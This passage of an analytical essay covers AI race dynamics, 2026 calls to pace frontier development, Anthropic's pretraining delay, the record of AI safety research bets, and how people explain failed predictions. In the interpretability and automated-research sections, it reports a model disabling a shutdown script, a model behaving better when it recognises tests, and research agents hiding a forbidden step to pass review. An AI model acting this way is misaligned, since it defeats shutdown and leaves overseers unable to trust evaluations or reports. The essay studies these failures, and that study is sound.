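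How much risk a team will accept depends on how much it hates losing, which the paper calls enmity. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that taking every precaution would require 26 weeks, and that the leader is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. Both teams know this. At an enmity of 1, the rival will take any risk for a chance to win, so the leader can spend only its 13-week lead on precautions. It takes half of the precautions and has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

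At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take all 26 weeks. The rival could overtake it only by taking less than half of the precautions itself, which would give it less than a 50 percent chance of earning 1 point. It lets the leader win because that gives it 0.5 points for certain. In general, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

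The paper finds that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, better information about how capable each team is can also raise it, because a team that knows it is in a close race has a stronger reason to cut corners. This gives some support to Anthropic's redactions and suggests that METR's headline finding could encourage rivals to hurry.

The model is exaggerated in some ways. It has a single finish line, while real companies release one AI system after another, and some precautions make a product easier to sell. It also doesn't let the teams make a deal. But it explains why a small lead is dangerous, and why distrust between companies matters as much as the size of the lead.

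Companies can also keep racing, even without hostility, if each thinks it is the safest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But a rival may believe the same about itself. Both would then continue, even if both thought that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 percent.

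### What a short delay costs

How much a company gives up by delaying depends on the size of its lead and whether its rivals delay too. A six-week delay uses up 46 percent of a 13-week lead if rivals keep going, and none of it if they also delay for six weeks.

| Lead before the delay | Left if rivals don't wait | Left if rivals wait three weeks | Left if rivals wait six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
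| 13 weeks | 7 weeks (46% used) | 10 weeks (23% used) | 13 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 20 weeks (23% used) | 23 weeks (12% used) | 26 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 46 weeks (12% used) | 49 weeks (6% used) | 52 weeks |

The first row roughly fits the race among American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. The other two rows fit the American lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most in the usual case. The same delay therefore looks like a serious setback to a company worried about OpenAI but a fairly minor one to a government worried about China.

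A company with a 13-week lead that waited six weeks on three occasions, while its rivals carried on, would end up five weeks behind. A careful company can delay once as a demonstration, but it can't slow down for long unless its rivals do too.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

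They asked for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to slow down yet. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei went further on September 12, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, and worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

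Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would slow down together with their governments' help, and an agreement with authoritarian governments would follow.

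Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how quickly Amodei's competitors agreed with him. Within an hour, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Musk's support was the most surprising because, although he had signed the 2023 letter, he had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown.

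Agreeing didn't require any company to slow down immediately, since Amodei's plan asked for coordination first. Late that night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Sacks had a point, because the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes. Altman partly accepted this, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Competition law is a real obstacle to rivals agreeing on how fast to develop their products, but it doesn't stop one company from delaying its own model.

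### What the companies had done by December

A week after Amodei's essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8 percent for Claude Fable. Some investors had begun to question Anthropic's lead among business customers. One source said Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision.

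OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that November. OpenAI had paused some of its work several times since August, but customers who compared only the products on sale would have seen no slowdown.

Anthropic's main response to its own appeal came on November 30. It had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January because, Amodei wrote, it now required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work in recent months. More than 100 others were now making the same move, including several of its most senior capability leads. Anthropic's halt to general releases had also delayed some launches.

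Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei sees this wait as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The waiting period slows research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, the new one makes it 2 times as fast, and a new model arrives every 60 days. In those 60 days, researchers would do 120 days' worth of work without the waiting period and 117.2 with it, a loss of about 2 percent. The rule would matter more if a new model were much more capable than the last, which is also when a new model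 would be most dangerous. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the period might grow longer.

The pretraining delay is more substantial, and it partly rebuts Sacks. Anthropic delayed its own model without waiting for a law, and it announced the delay after the midterm elections, so the delay is unlikely to have been an election-season trick. But it is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, and as far as public reports show, no rival had matched it by early December. A day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

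It is also unclear how much of the delay Anthropic's own rules required. A few weeks earlier, the company said it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under its February policy, reaching that threshold requires a delay only in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Amodei's remark that the companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests he doesn't think Anthropic has a large lead. He presented the delay as voluntary.

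### Reasons for doubt

The timing is a reason to suspect that all this was publicity for Anthropic's initial public offering. Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing the offering and the second 11 days after its shares began trading. ABC News reports that the offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, and that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Anthropic announced the delay. The analyst Nick Patience puts the company's value at the offering price at nearly $1.5 trillion, so that day's rise was worth roughly $260 billion. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss.

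However, frightening people about AI was a risky way to prepare for a share sale. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported in early November that potential investors doubted whether Anthropic could go ahead that month. Altman cited safety concerns as a reason to put off OpenAI's listing. Perhaps a company in that position would want to look responsible to calm the public and avoid harsh rules. By the end of November, as Nolan notes, Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. These motives would explain why Anthropic announced the delay so prominently, but they don't show that the delay was fake.

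Another suspicion is that Anthropic gave up nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a product. If so, the gap in pretraining would be part of the normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker if the delay was real and happened to be convenient, since employees would then have no lie to expose.

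A shortage of computing power would have made the delay even more convenient. Patience cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. If Anthropic did not have enough chips for its customers, postponing a huge training run would have freed chips to serve more of them. Some of its future supply was also uncertain, because one supplier had missed a deadline and another had not yet found financing.

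This is a good reason to think that the delay was a smaller sacrifice than Amodei implied. It does not explain the rest of what Anthropic did, because moving more than 100 people, including senior capability leads, to safety work doesn't free up any chips and uses skilled researchers, who are also scarce. The shortage and the safety concerns could both have been real, and each would have made it easier for Anthropic to act on the other.

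Sacks and others in Silicon Valley raised a different objection, that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. But he also argued that a mutual limit on self-improving AI, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," would leave each side with most of its advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles and preserved deterrence.

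AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* rejects the objection's assumption that China's progress does not depend on America's. It argues that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms and weights, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. If half of China's progress depends on the American frontier in this way, a six-week American delay would also hold China back by about three weeks, and a 26-week lead would shrink to 23 weeks instead of 20. Nobody knows the true share, and it may be falling if American companies are getting better at preventing copying. Better security for model weights, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for the delay, would protect more of the lead.

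Competition with China is a good argument against a long American slowdown without an agreement, but a weak argument against a six-week one. It is also an odd argument for the companies to rely on, because their closest competitors are each other.

### What would show a real slowdown

A delay as short as Anthropic's would not show up in test scores. If the company is improving its models at twice its old pace, and the delay stops all progress for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, instead of 104. Its average pace would fall from 2 times the old one to about 1.8 times, a change well inside METR's margin of error. The average would fall to the old pace only if Anthropic made no progress for half the year.

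The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle whether they slowed down. The most useful figures would be the computing power each company uses per month for pretraining, later training and research experiments. If a company stopped pretraining and used the freed chips for the other two, it changed the order of its work without slowing down. If it used them to serve customers or do safety research, it did slow down, whatever its motive.

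Dates are easier to publish. Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun and, as far as public reports show, had not said beforehand that pretraining would start in November, so outsiders have to trust its account of the original date. To get credit for the next delay, a company could give an outside evaluator its planned start date in advance, along with the security and alignment standards it had to meet before starting. METR has already examined training compute, staffing and unreleased models at Anthropic, so Anthropic could share this information with METR without disclosing much more.

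Over a longer period, capability scores would become useful again. If the companies were pacing themselves, their combined scores should rise more slowly for at least a year, even when researchers include unreleased models. If only public releases slowed, that would mean the companies were withholding their best models, which could make self-improvement harder for outsiders to see.

Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, it will have kept its promise to wait six weeks, but that won't show whether it met the higher standard of satisfactory progress. So far, only people who work for Anthropic have to be satisfied with that progress.

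## Whether safety research met its own targets

Anthropic will be judging research as well as its own conduct when it decides in January whether its safety work has advanced enough for pretraining to start. A company can keep most promises by deciding to, but a research bet can fail even if everyone works on it in good faith. Several groups have made such bets with a target date or a test.

### MIRI's search for foundations

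MIRI bet that people could work out the mathematics of reasoning and goal-seeking before anyone built a dangerous AI. Starting in 2013, it concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of what it means to hold beliefs and make decisions. Simple theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, but a real AI is part of the world it reasons about. That world may also match none of the AI's hypotheses.

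In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort to new projects that involved much more engineering. It hoped to find a way to build AI without gradient descent, the method that produces today's models by adjusting their numbers in many small steps. People were supposed to be able to follow the reasoning of an AI built this way. MIRI gave no date, but it had to finish before somebody else built advanced AI with gradient descent.

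MIRI kept most of this work private. In December 2019, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly for a field that was "working under a deadline".

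MIRI's admission was unusually candid, since outsiders had not seen the work and MIRI could have gone on calling it promising for years. But because the work was secret, outsiders also could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was right.

The statement covered the projects begun in 2017, not agent foundations as a whole, and MIRI kept publishing theory. One employee, discussing MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Shaping how people discuss agency is an achievement, but much less than MIRI originally wanted.

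MIRI announced in January 2024 that it was shifting from research to policy, partly in response to the pace of AI progress. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll, most of its researchers predicted human-level AI in less than ten years. MIRI thought alignment research would probably produce results too late unless policy gave it more time, though it had not concluded that alignment was impossible.

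### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. According to a footnote, a solution had to come with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This was a demanding test because OpenAI's own judgment was not enough to pass it, though OpenAI did not specify how many people had to be convinced.

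The team planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence. To check that they could trust this AI, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them.

Jan Leike set out the intermediate steps in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview. He wanted the team to know by mid-2025 which methods would make the automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. He aimed to automate 99 or even 99.9 percent of the work, because the part left to people limits how fast research can go. If AI does its share almost instantly, research can go at most 10 times faster when people do 10 percent of the work, and at most 100 times faster when they do 1 percent.

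Leike also said in advance that a delay would be excusable if models turned out to be too weak to do research, because the danger would then be further off too. If the models were ready but the alignment methods were not, he said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before either of Leike's checkpoints, and had given it far less computing power than promised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* reported that other teams would absorb its work and that John Schulman, a co-founder, would lead research on the risks from more powerful models. By August 2024, Schulman and several other safety researchers had also left, according to Fortune (2024). After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more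 testing of models under development and less of the theoretical work on future models that had been the team's whole purpose.

In October 2025, Altman announced new targets for OpenAI: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target on time. The assistant carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

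In 2023, OpenAI promised to solve alignment by a certain date, using an automated researcher. Its new targets are similar, but the deadline, March 2028, is for building the researcher itself. OpenAI adds that the researcher could also work on alignment, but the company could meet this target without solving any alignment problem.

The original deadline is still seven months away. But in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that nobody yet knew how to align models too capable for people to understand. OpenAI in effect abandoned the goal when it disbanded the team. The premise that a company would pay for the research failed, so the scientific premise remains untested.

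### Looking inside models

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He feared this would be too late, since he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

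Interpreting a model is hard because it learns more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can partly untangle them with a sparse autoencoder, which finds combinations of neurons, called features, that each represent a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the features Anthropic found were perhaps 3 percent of the total.

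He also described a test of these tools in which one team secretly planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability. "Most model problems" is hard to score because nobody knows how many problems a real model has, whereas the organizers of such a test know how many they planted. If Anthropic found 40 problems in a model, that would be most of them if there were 60 but only a tenth if there were 400. "By 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

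Some interpretability researchers doubted that their tools would ever reliably detect deceptive AI. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues for treating interpretability as one safeguard among several, though its author had once believed the tools would be that reliable.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models. The team explains why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what the improvement was useful for.

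The team learned more from tasks with a clear result. It had predicted that a detector built from sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. They were still useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal, but the team decided that they did not justify so much of the field's effort.

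The team now chooses tasks that stand in for a safety goal and tries the simplest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its internals. The reasoning was unclear about whether finishing the math problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the researchers specified that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

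The team's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had also become better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate of misbehavior rose from 0 to about 8 percent. Interpretability had revealed a problem that the ordinary tests missed, which is what Amodei wanted from it. But the researchers already had this problem in mind, and a reliable scan would also have to find problems that nobody suspected.

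Introspection adapters, a 2026 technique that Anthropic describes on its *Alignment Science Blog*, come closer to that. The technique trains a model to report behaviors it picked up during fine-tuning, and it works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. Investigators don't have to guess the behavior first, but they must trust the report, which is a weakness if they are looking for deception.

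*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a similar worry, that tools for putting a model's internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. It argues more generally that judging interpretability by performance on tasks will crowd out work that leads to understanding. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post likewise argued that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries around their later uses. Another, who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021, thought the disappointment had been foreseeable. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time.

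### AI as an alignment researcher

The 2024 plan depended on AI being able to do useful alignment research before it became too powerful to trust. In 2023, Leike's team tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it was not smart enough to help much.

Leike reported that by January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code for Anthropic's alignment work and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is evidence that the tools were useful, but a poll of managers at the company that makes them can't show how much the research improved.

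*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more direct test that Anthropic ran that spring. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap that training closes between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the strong model could reach 80 percent, and training brings it to 75 percent, the score is 0.75.

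Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and scored 0.23. The copies of Claude then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on new math tasks and 0.47 on coding. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Kirchner was one of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Teams of five AI agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models. For each failure, the agents spent up to 48 hours repeatedly training a model and receiving its scores on several tests.

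The scoring penalized methods that did well on one test but neglected the others. Each test measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the agents had closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these results. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average would be 63 percent, but the geometric mean would be 43 percent. The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task). They also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

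The agents' methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, and the humans' ideas closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

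The experiment closest to Superalignment's plan used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten failures in the study, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through further extensive reinforcement learning.

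AI can already make progress on alignment problems that have a good measure of success, but many of the hardest problems lack one, including how to supervise a model whose work people can't check. Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on such "fuzzy" tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. He thought researchers could partly compensate by having AI try many ideas and keep the best. But someone still has to recognize the best ideas, and the agents sometimes cheated. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 runs. Some agents had hidden a forbidden step so that their method would pass review.

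A reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects itself partly because different researchers make different mistakes, which copies of one model may not do. If five reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. Using models from several companies would help, though less if the companies trained them on similar data.

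Whether this help comes early enough also depends on how much AI speeds up capabilities research. Leike argued in 2023 that automation would favor alignment because the field was small. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment. If AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to each side, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. But if AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio stays the same and dangerous models arrive sooner. The first outcome requires companies to give alignment far more computing power per person than they give capabilities.

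Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its research organization used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, but this covers all of its research, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a separate figure for safety. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written in March, judged that models were becoming better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The prediction that AI would help in time has therefore partly held. AI began to help while people could still read and check most of its work, but it has not yet helped with the problems where the plan needed it most.

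### Missed dates and refuted premises

The research bets failed in different ways. A group that missed its target date may only have needed more time, but more time would not have helped if its premise was false.

| Bet | Outcome by December 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 projects | Failed, by MIRI's own account | Unknown: the work was slow, and the theory may also have been wrong |
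| Superalignment | Withdrawn in practice before the deadline | OpenAI did not provide the promised resources |
| Sparse autoencoders make better detectors | Failed | The premise was mostly false |
| Interpretability detects most model problems by 2027 | Not yet due on the later reading | Nobody has defined "most" |
| AI helps with alignment in time | Partly held | The help is weakest on problems without a clear score |

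In safety research, a missed deadline can do as much harm as a false premise, because a correct theory is of little use if it is finished after the AI it was meant for. But the two problems call for different responses. If MIRI's theory was sound but needed more time, a pause in AI development would make it worth reviving, whereas if it was wrong, a pause would only give people time to try something else.

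Publishing a target did not clearly make failure easier to admit. MIRI and Google DeepMind's team had set no public deadline, and both explained in detail what had disappointed them. OpenAI had a deadline, a standard of success and Leike's promise to tell the public, but it replaced the goal without a similar explanation. By then, the people who had made the promise had left. Four or five cases can't establish a rule, but it seems to have mattered more whether the people who set the goal were still in charge of it.

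The researchers also had less to lose by being honest. MIRI and Google DeepMind's team could drop a method and start on another, and one commenter thanked Nanda because "most people pivot quietly". A company that admits missing a safety target may have to delay a product. This is a reason to expect more candor about research than about pauses, and to watch what happens when a company's release of a model depends on a research result.

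Small tests did more than distant deadlines to change researchers' minds. Google DeepMind's team made a specific prediction about detectors and could see that it was wrong without waiting for the ambitious program to fail. Chen and colleagues similarly required each agent to describe its method in writing before it saw any results. Anthropic could set a similar test for its 2027 target by having outsiders plant a known number of flaws in a model, then publishing how many its tools found and how many false alarms they raised.

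## How the field changed its mind, and when it explained failure away

Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that its detectors would work better than older ones, saw that they mostly didn't, and changed course. The results of a strategy are rarely so clear. When a company drops a promise or a government ignores a warning, the people who were relying on that promise or warning can nearly always explain what went wrong, and sometimes they are right. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed ways to tell whether someone who explains a failure has also learned from it.

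### Revisions that predict something new

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought it could be rational to keep a theory after one of its predictions failed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he divided a research program into a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of extra assumptions. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and also assumptions about the masses and positions of the sun and the other planets. If the planet is somewhere else, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but the astronomer can't work out which by logic alone. Scientists usually keep the core and change an assumption, for instance by supposing that an unseen body is pulling the planet off course.

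Lakatos called a research program progressive if its revisions predicted things that neither its earlier versions nor its rivals had predicted, and if some of those predictions came true. He called it degenerating if its revisions predicted nothing new, or if the new predictions kept failing. In the 1840s, astronomers explained the odd path of Uranus by supposing that there was another planet, looked where the calculations pointed, and found Neptune. They later proposed another planet to explain the odd path of Mercury, but no such planet existed. Both revisions were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, and both made predictions that could have failed.

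Lakatos's example of a degenerating program was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized country. After it happened in Russia instead, they came up with a theory to explain why.

Strategies for AI safety have a similar structure. The core of the case for working with frontier companies is that careful people do more good inside the race than outside it. The protective belt includes the assumptions that companies will pause when tests show danger, that the tests will be clear, and that rivals will follow a good example. Supporters can give up one of these assumptions and reasonably keep the core, as long as they replace it with one that also makes predictions. Lakatos gave scientists no deadline for abandoning a degenerating program, because such programs sometimes recover, but a plan for making AI safe has to work before dangerous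 AI arrives.

### The usual defenses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from political experts and asked the ones who had been wrong to explain themselves. Many said that the conditions for their prediction had never arisen, that the event had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, notes that experts often asked for credit when their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none of them gave the same credit to rivals. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Some who had been confident in their own forecasts ended up sounding like radical skeptics about forecasting in general.

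Any of these defenses can be true. The table suggests what someone offering one should have done, or be willing to do, before others accept it.

| Defense | When it deserves some credit |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | The forecaster stated the conditions beforehand, and outsiders can check them |
| It almost happened | The forecaster gives rivals the same credit for their near misses |
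| Only the timing was off | The forecaster sets a new date and becomes less confident if it passes |
| It was the right mistake | The forecaster said beforehand which error would be worse, and gave a probability |
| Nobody can predict such things | The forecaster stops making confident predictions about them |

### The flying saucer study

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of failed predictions, argues that failure can strengthen a belief. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists reported that when neither came, committed members kept their belief and tried harder to spread it. A year later, Festinger used the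 case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike contradictions between their beliefs and the facts, and often reduce the discomfort by reinterpreting the facts.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been looking for converts well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of its leading members, had sent two press releases and lost his university job after trying to convert patients. After the flood failed to come, the group fell apart, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up.

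The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he expressed doubts, walked out, and came back saying his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that became the book's main evidence only after he returned. In it, she explained that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Kelly adds that later studies of other groups generally did not find the same effect, and that several found less recruiting after a failed prophecy.

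Aaron Gulyas, a historian interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, doubts that this disposes of the theory. He objects that Kelly says too little about how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly counts only belief in the flood and in the message that explained its absence, which Martin soon gave up. Gulyas counts her wider view of the world, which she kept. The same distinction matters in AI safety, because a person can stop believing that companies will pause and still become more convinced than ever that working with companies is right. The two beliefs therefore need to be scored separately.

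The correction also affects an idea popular in the field itself. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's paper, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" used the book as a source. Yudkowsky argued that when events contradict a group's beliefs, the doubters leave first, so the remaining members are more extreme on average. This may be true of some groups, but Martin's group is no longer good evidence for it. One response to Kelly's paper noted that Festinger's team had also made a surprising prediction that turned out to be wrong.

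So there is no good reason to assume that people in AI safety will stick with a failed strategy, and we can check the record to see whether they have.

### What it costs to rescue a strategy

A small calculation shows why a convenient explanation is not free. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a strategy is sound. If it is sound, there is a 0.3 probability that a certain company will break its promise. If it is not, the probability is 0.8. The company then breaks its promise. By Bayes' rule, the observer's credence in the strategy should fall to

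(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 27 percent.

A supporter now explains that the strategy only works if rivals join, and that they haven't. That would make a breach likely even if the strategy is sound, so the supporter raises the probability of a breach under a sound strategy from 0.3 to 0.7. The same calculation now gives a 47 percent chance that the strategy is sound, and the breach seems to be only weak evidence against it.

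But the revised strategy predicts much less. Had the company kept its promise, the observer's credence in the original strategy would have risen to 78 percent, and in the revised one to only 60 percent. Supporters who use the new condition to protect the strategy have to accept that good news would also have been weaker evidence for it.

The revised strategy is also less useful as a plan. If there is a 40 percent chance that rivals will ever join, the chance that the strategy is sound and its condition will be met is 40 percent of 47 percent, or about 19 percent. That is lower than the 27 percent the supporter was trying to avoid.

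A revision can regain some of this credence by making a new prediction that could fail. Suppose it implies that the company will keep its next promise once its rivals have made the same one. The probability of this is 0.9 if the revised strategy is sound and 0.4 if it is not. If the company keeps that promise, credence rises from 47 to 66 percent.

The timing of the condition also matters. If the supporter stated it before the breach, 0.7 was the strategy's prediction all along and there is nothing to excuse. METR can fairly say this about careless rivals, since its 2023 proposal included an exception for them. Anthropic has a weaker claim to this defense, because its first policy barely included such an exception.

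### What people thought beforehand

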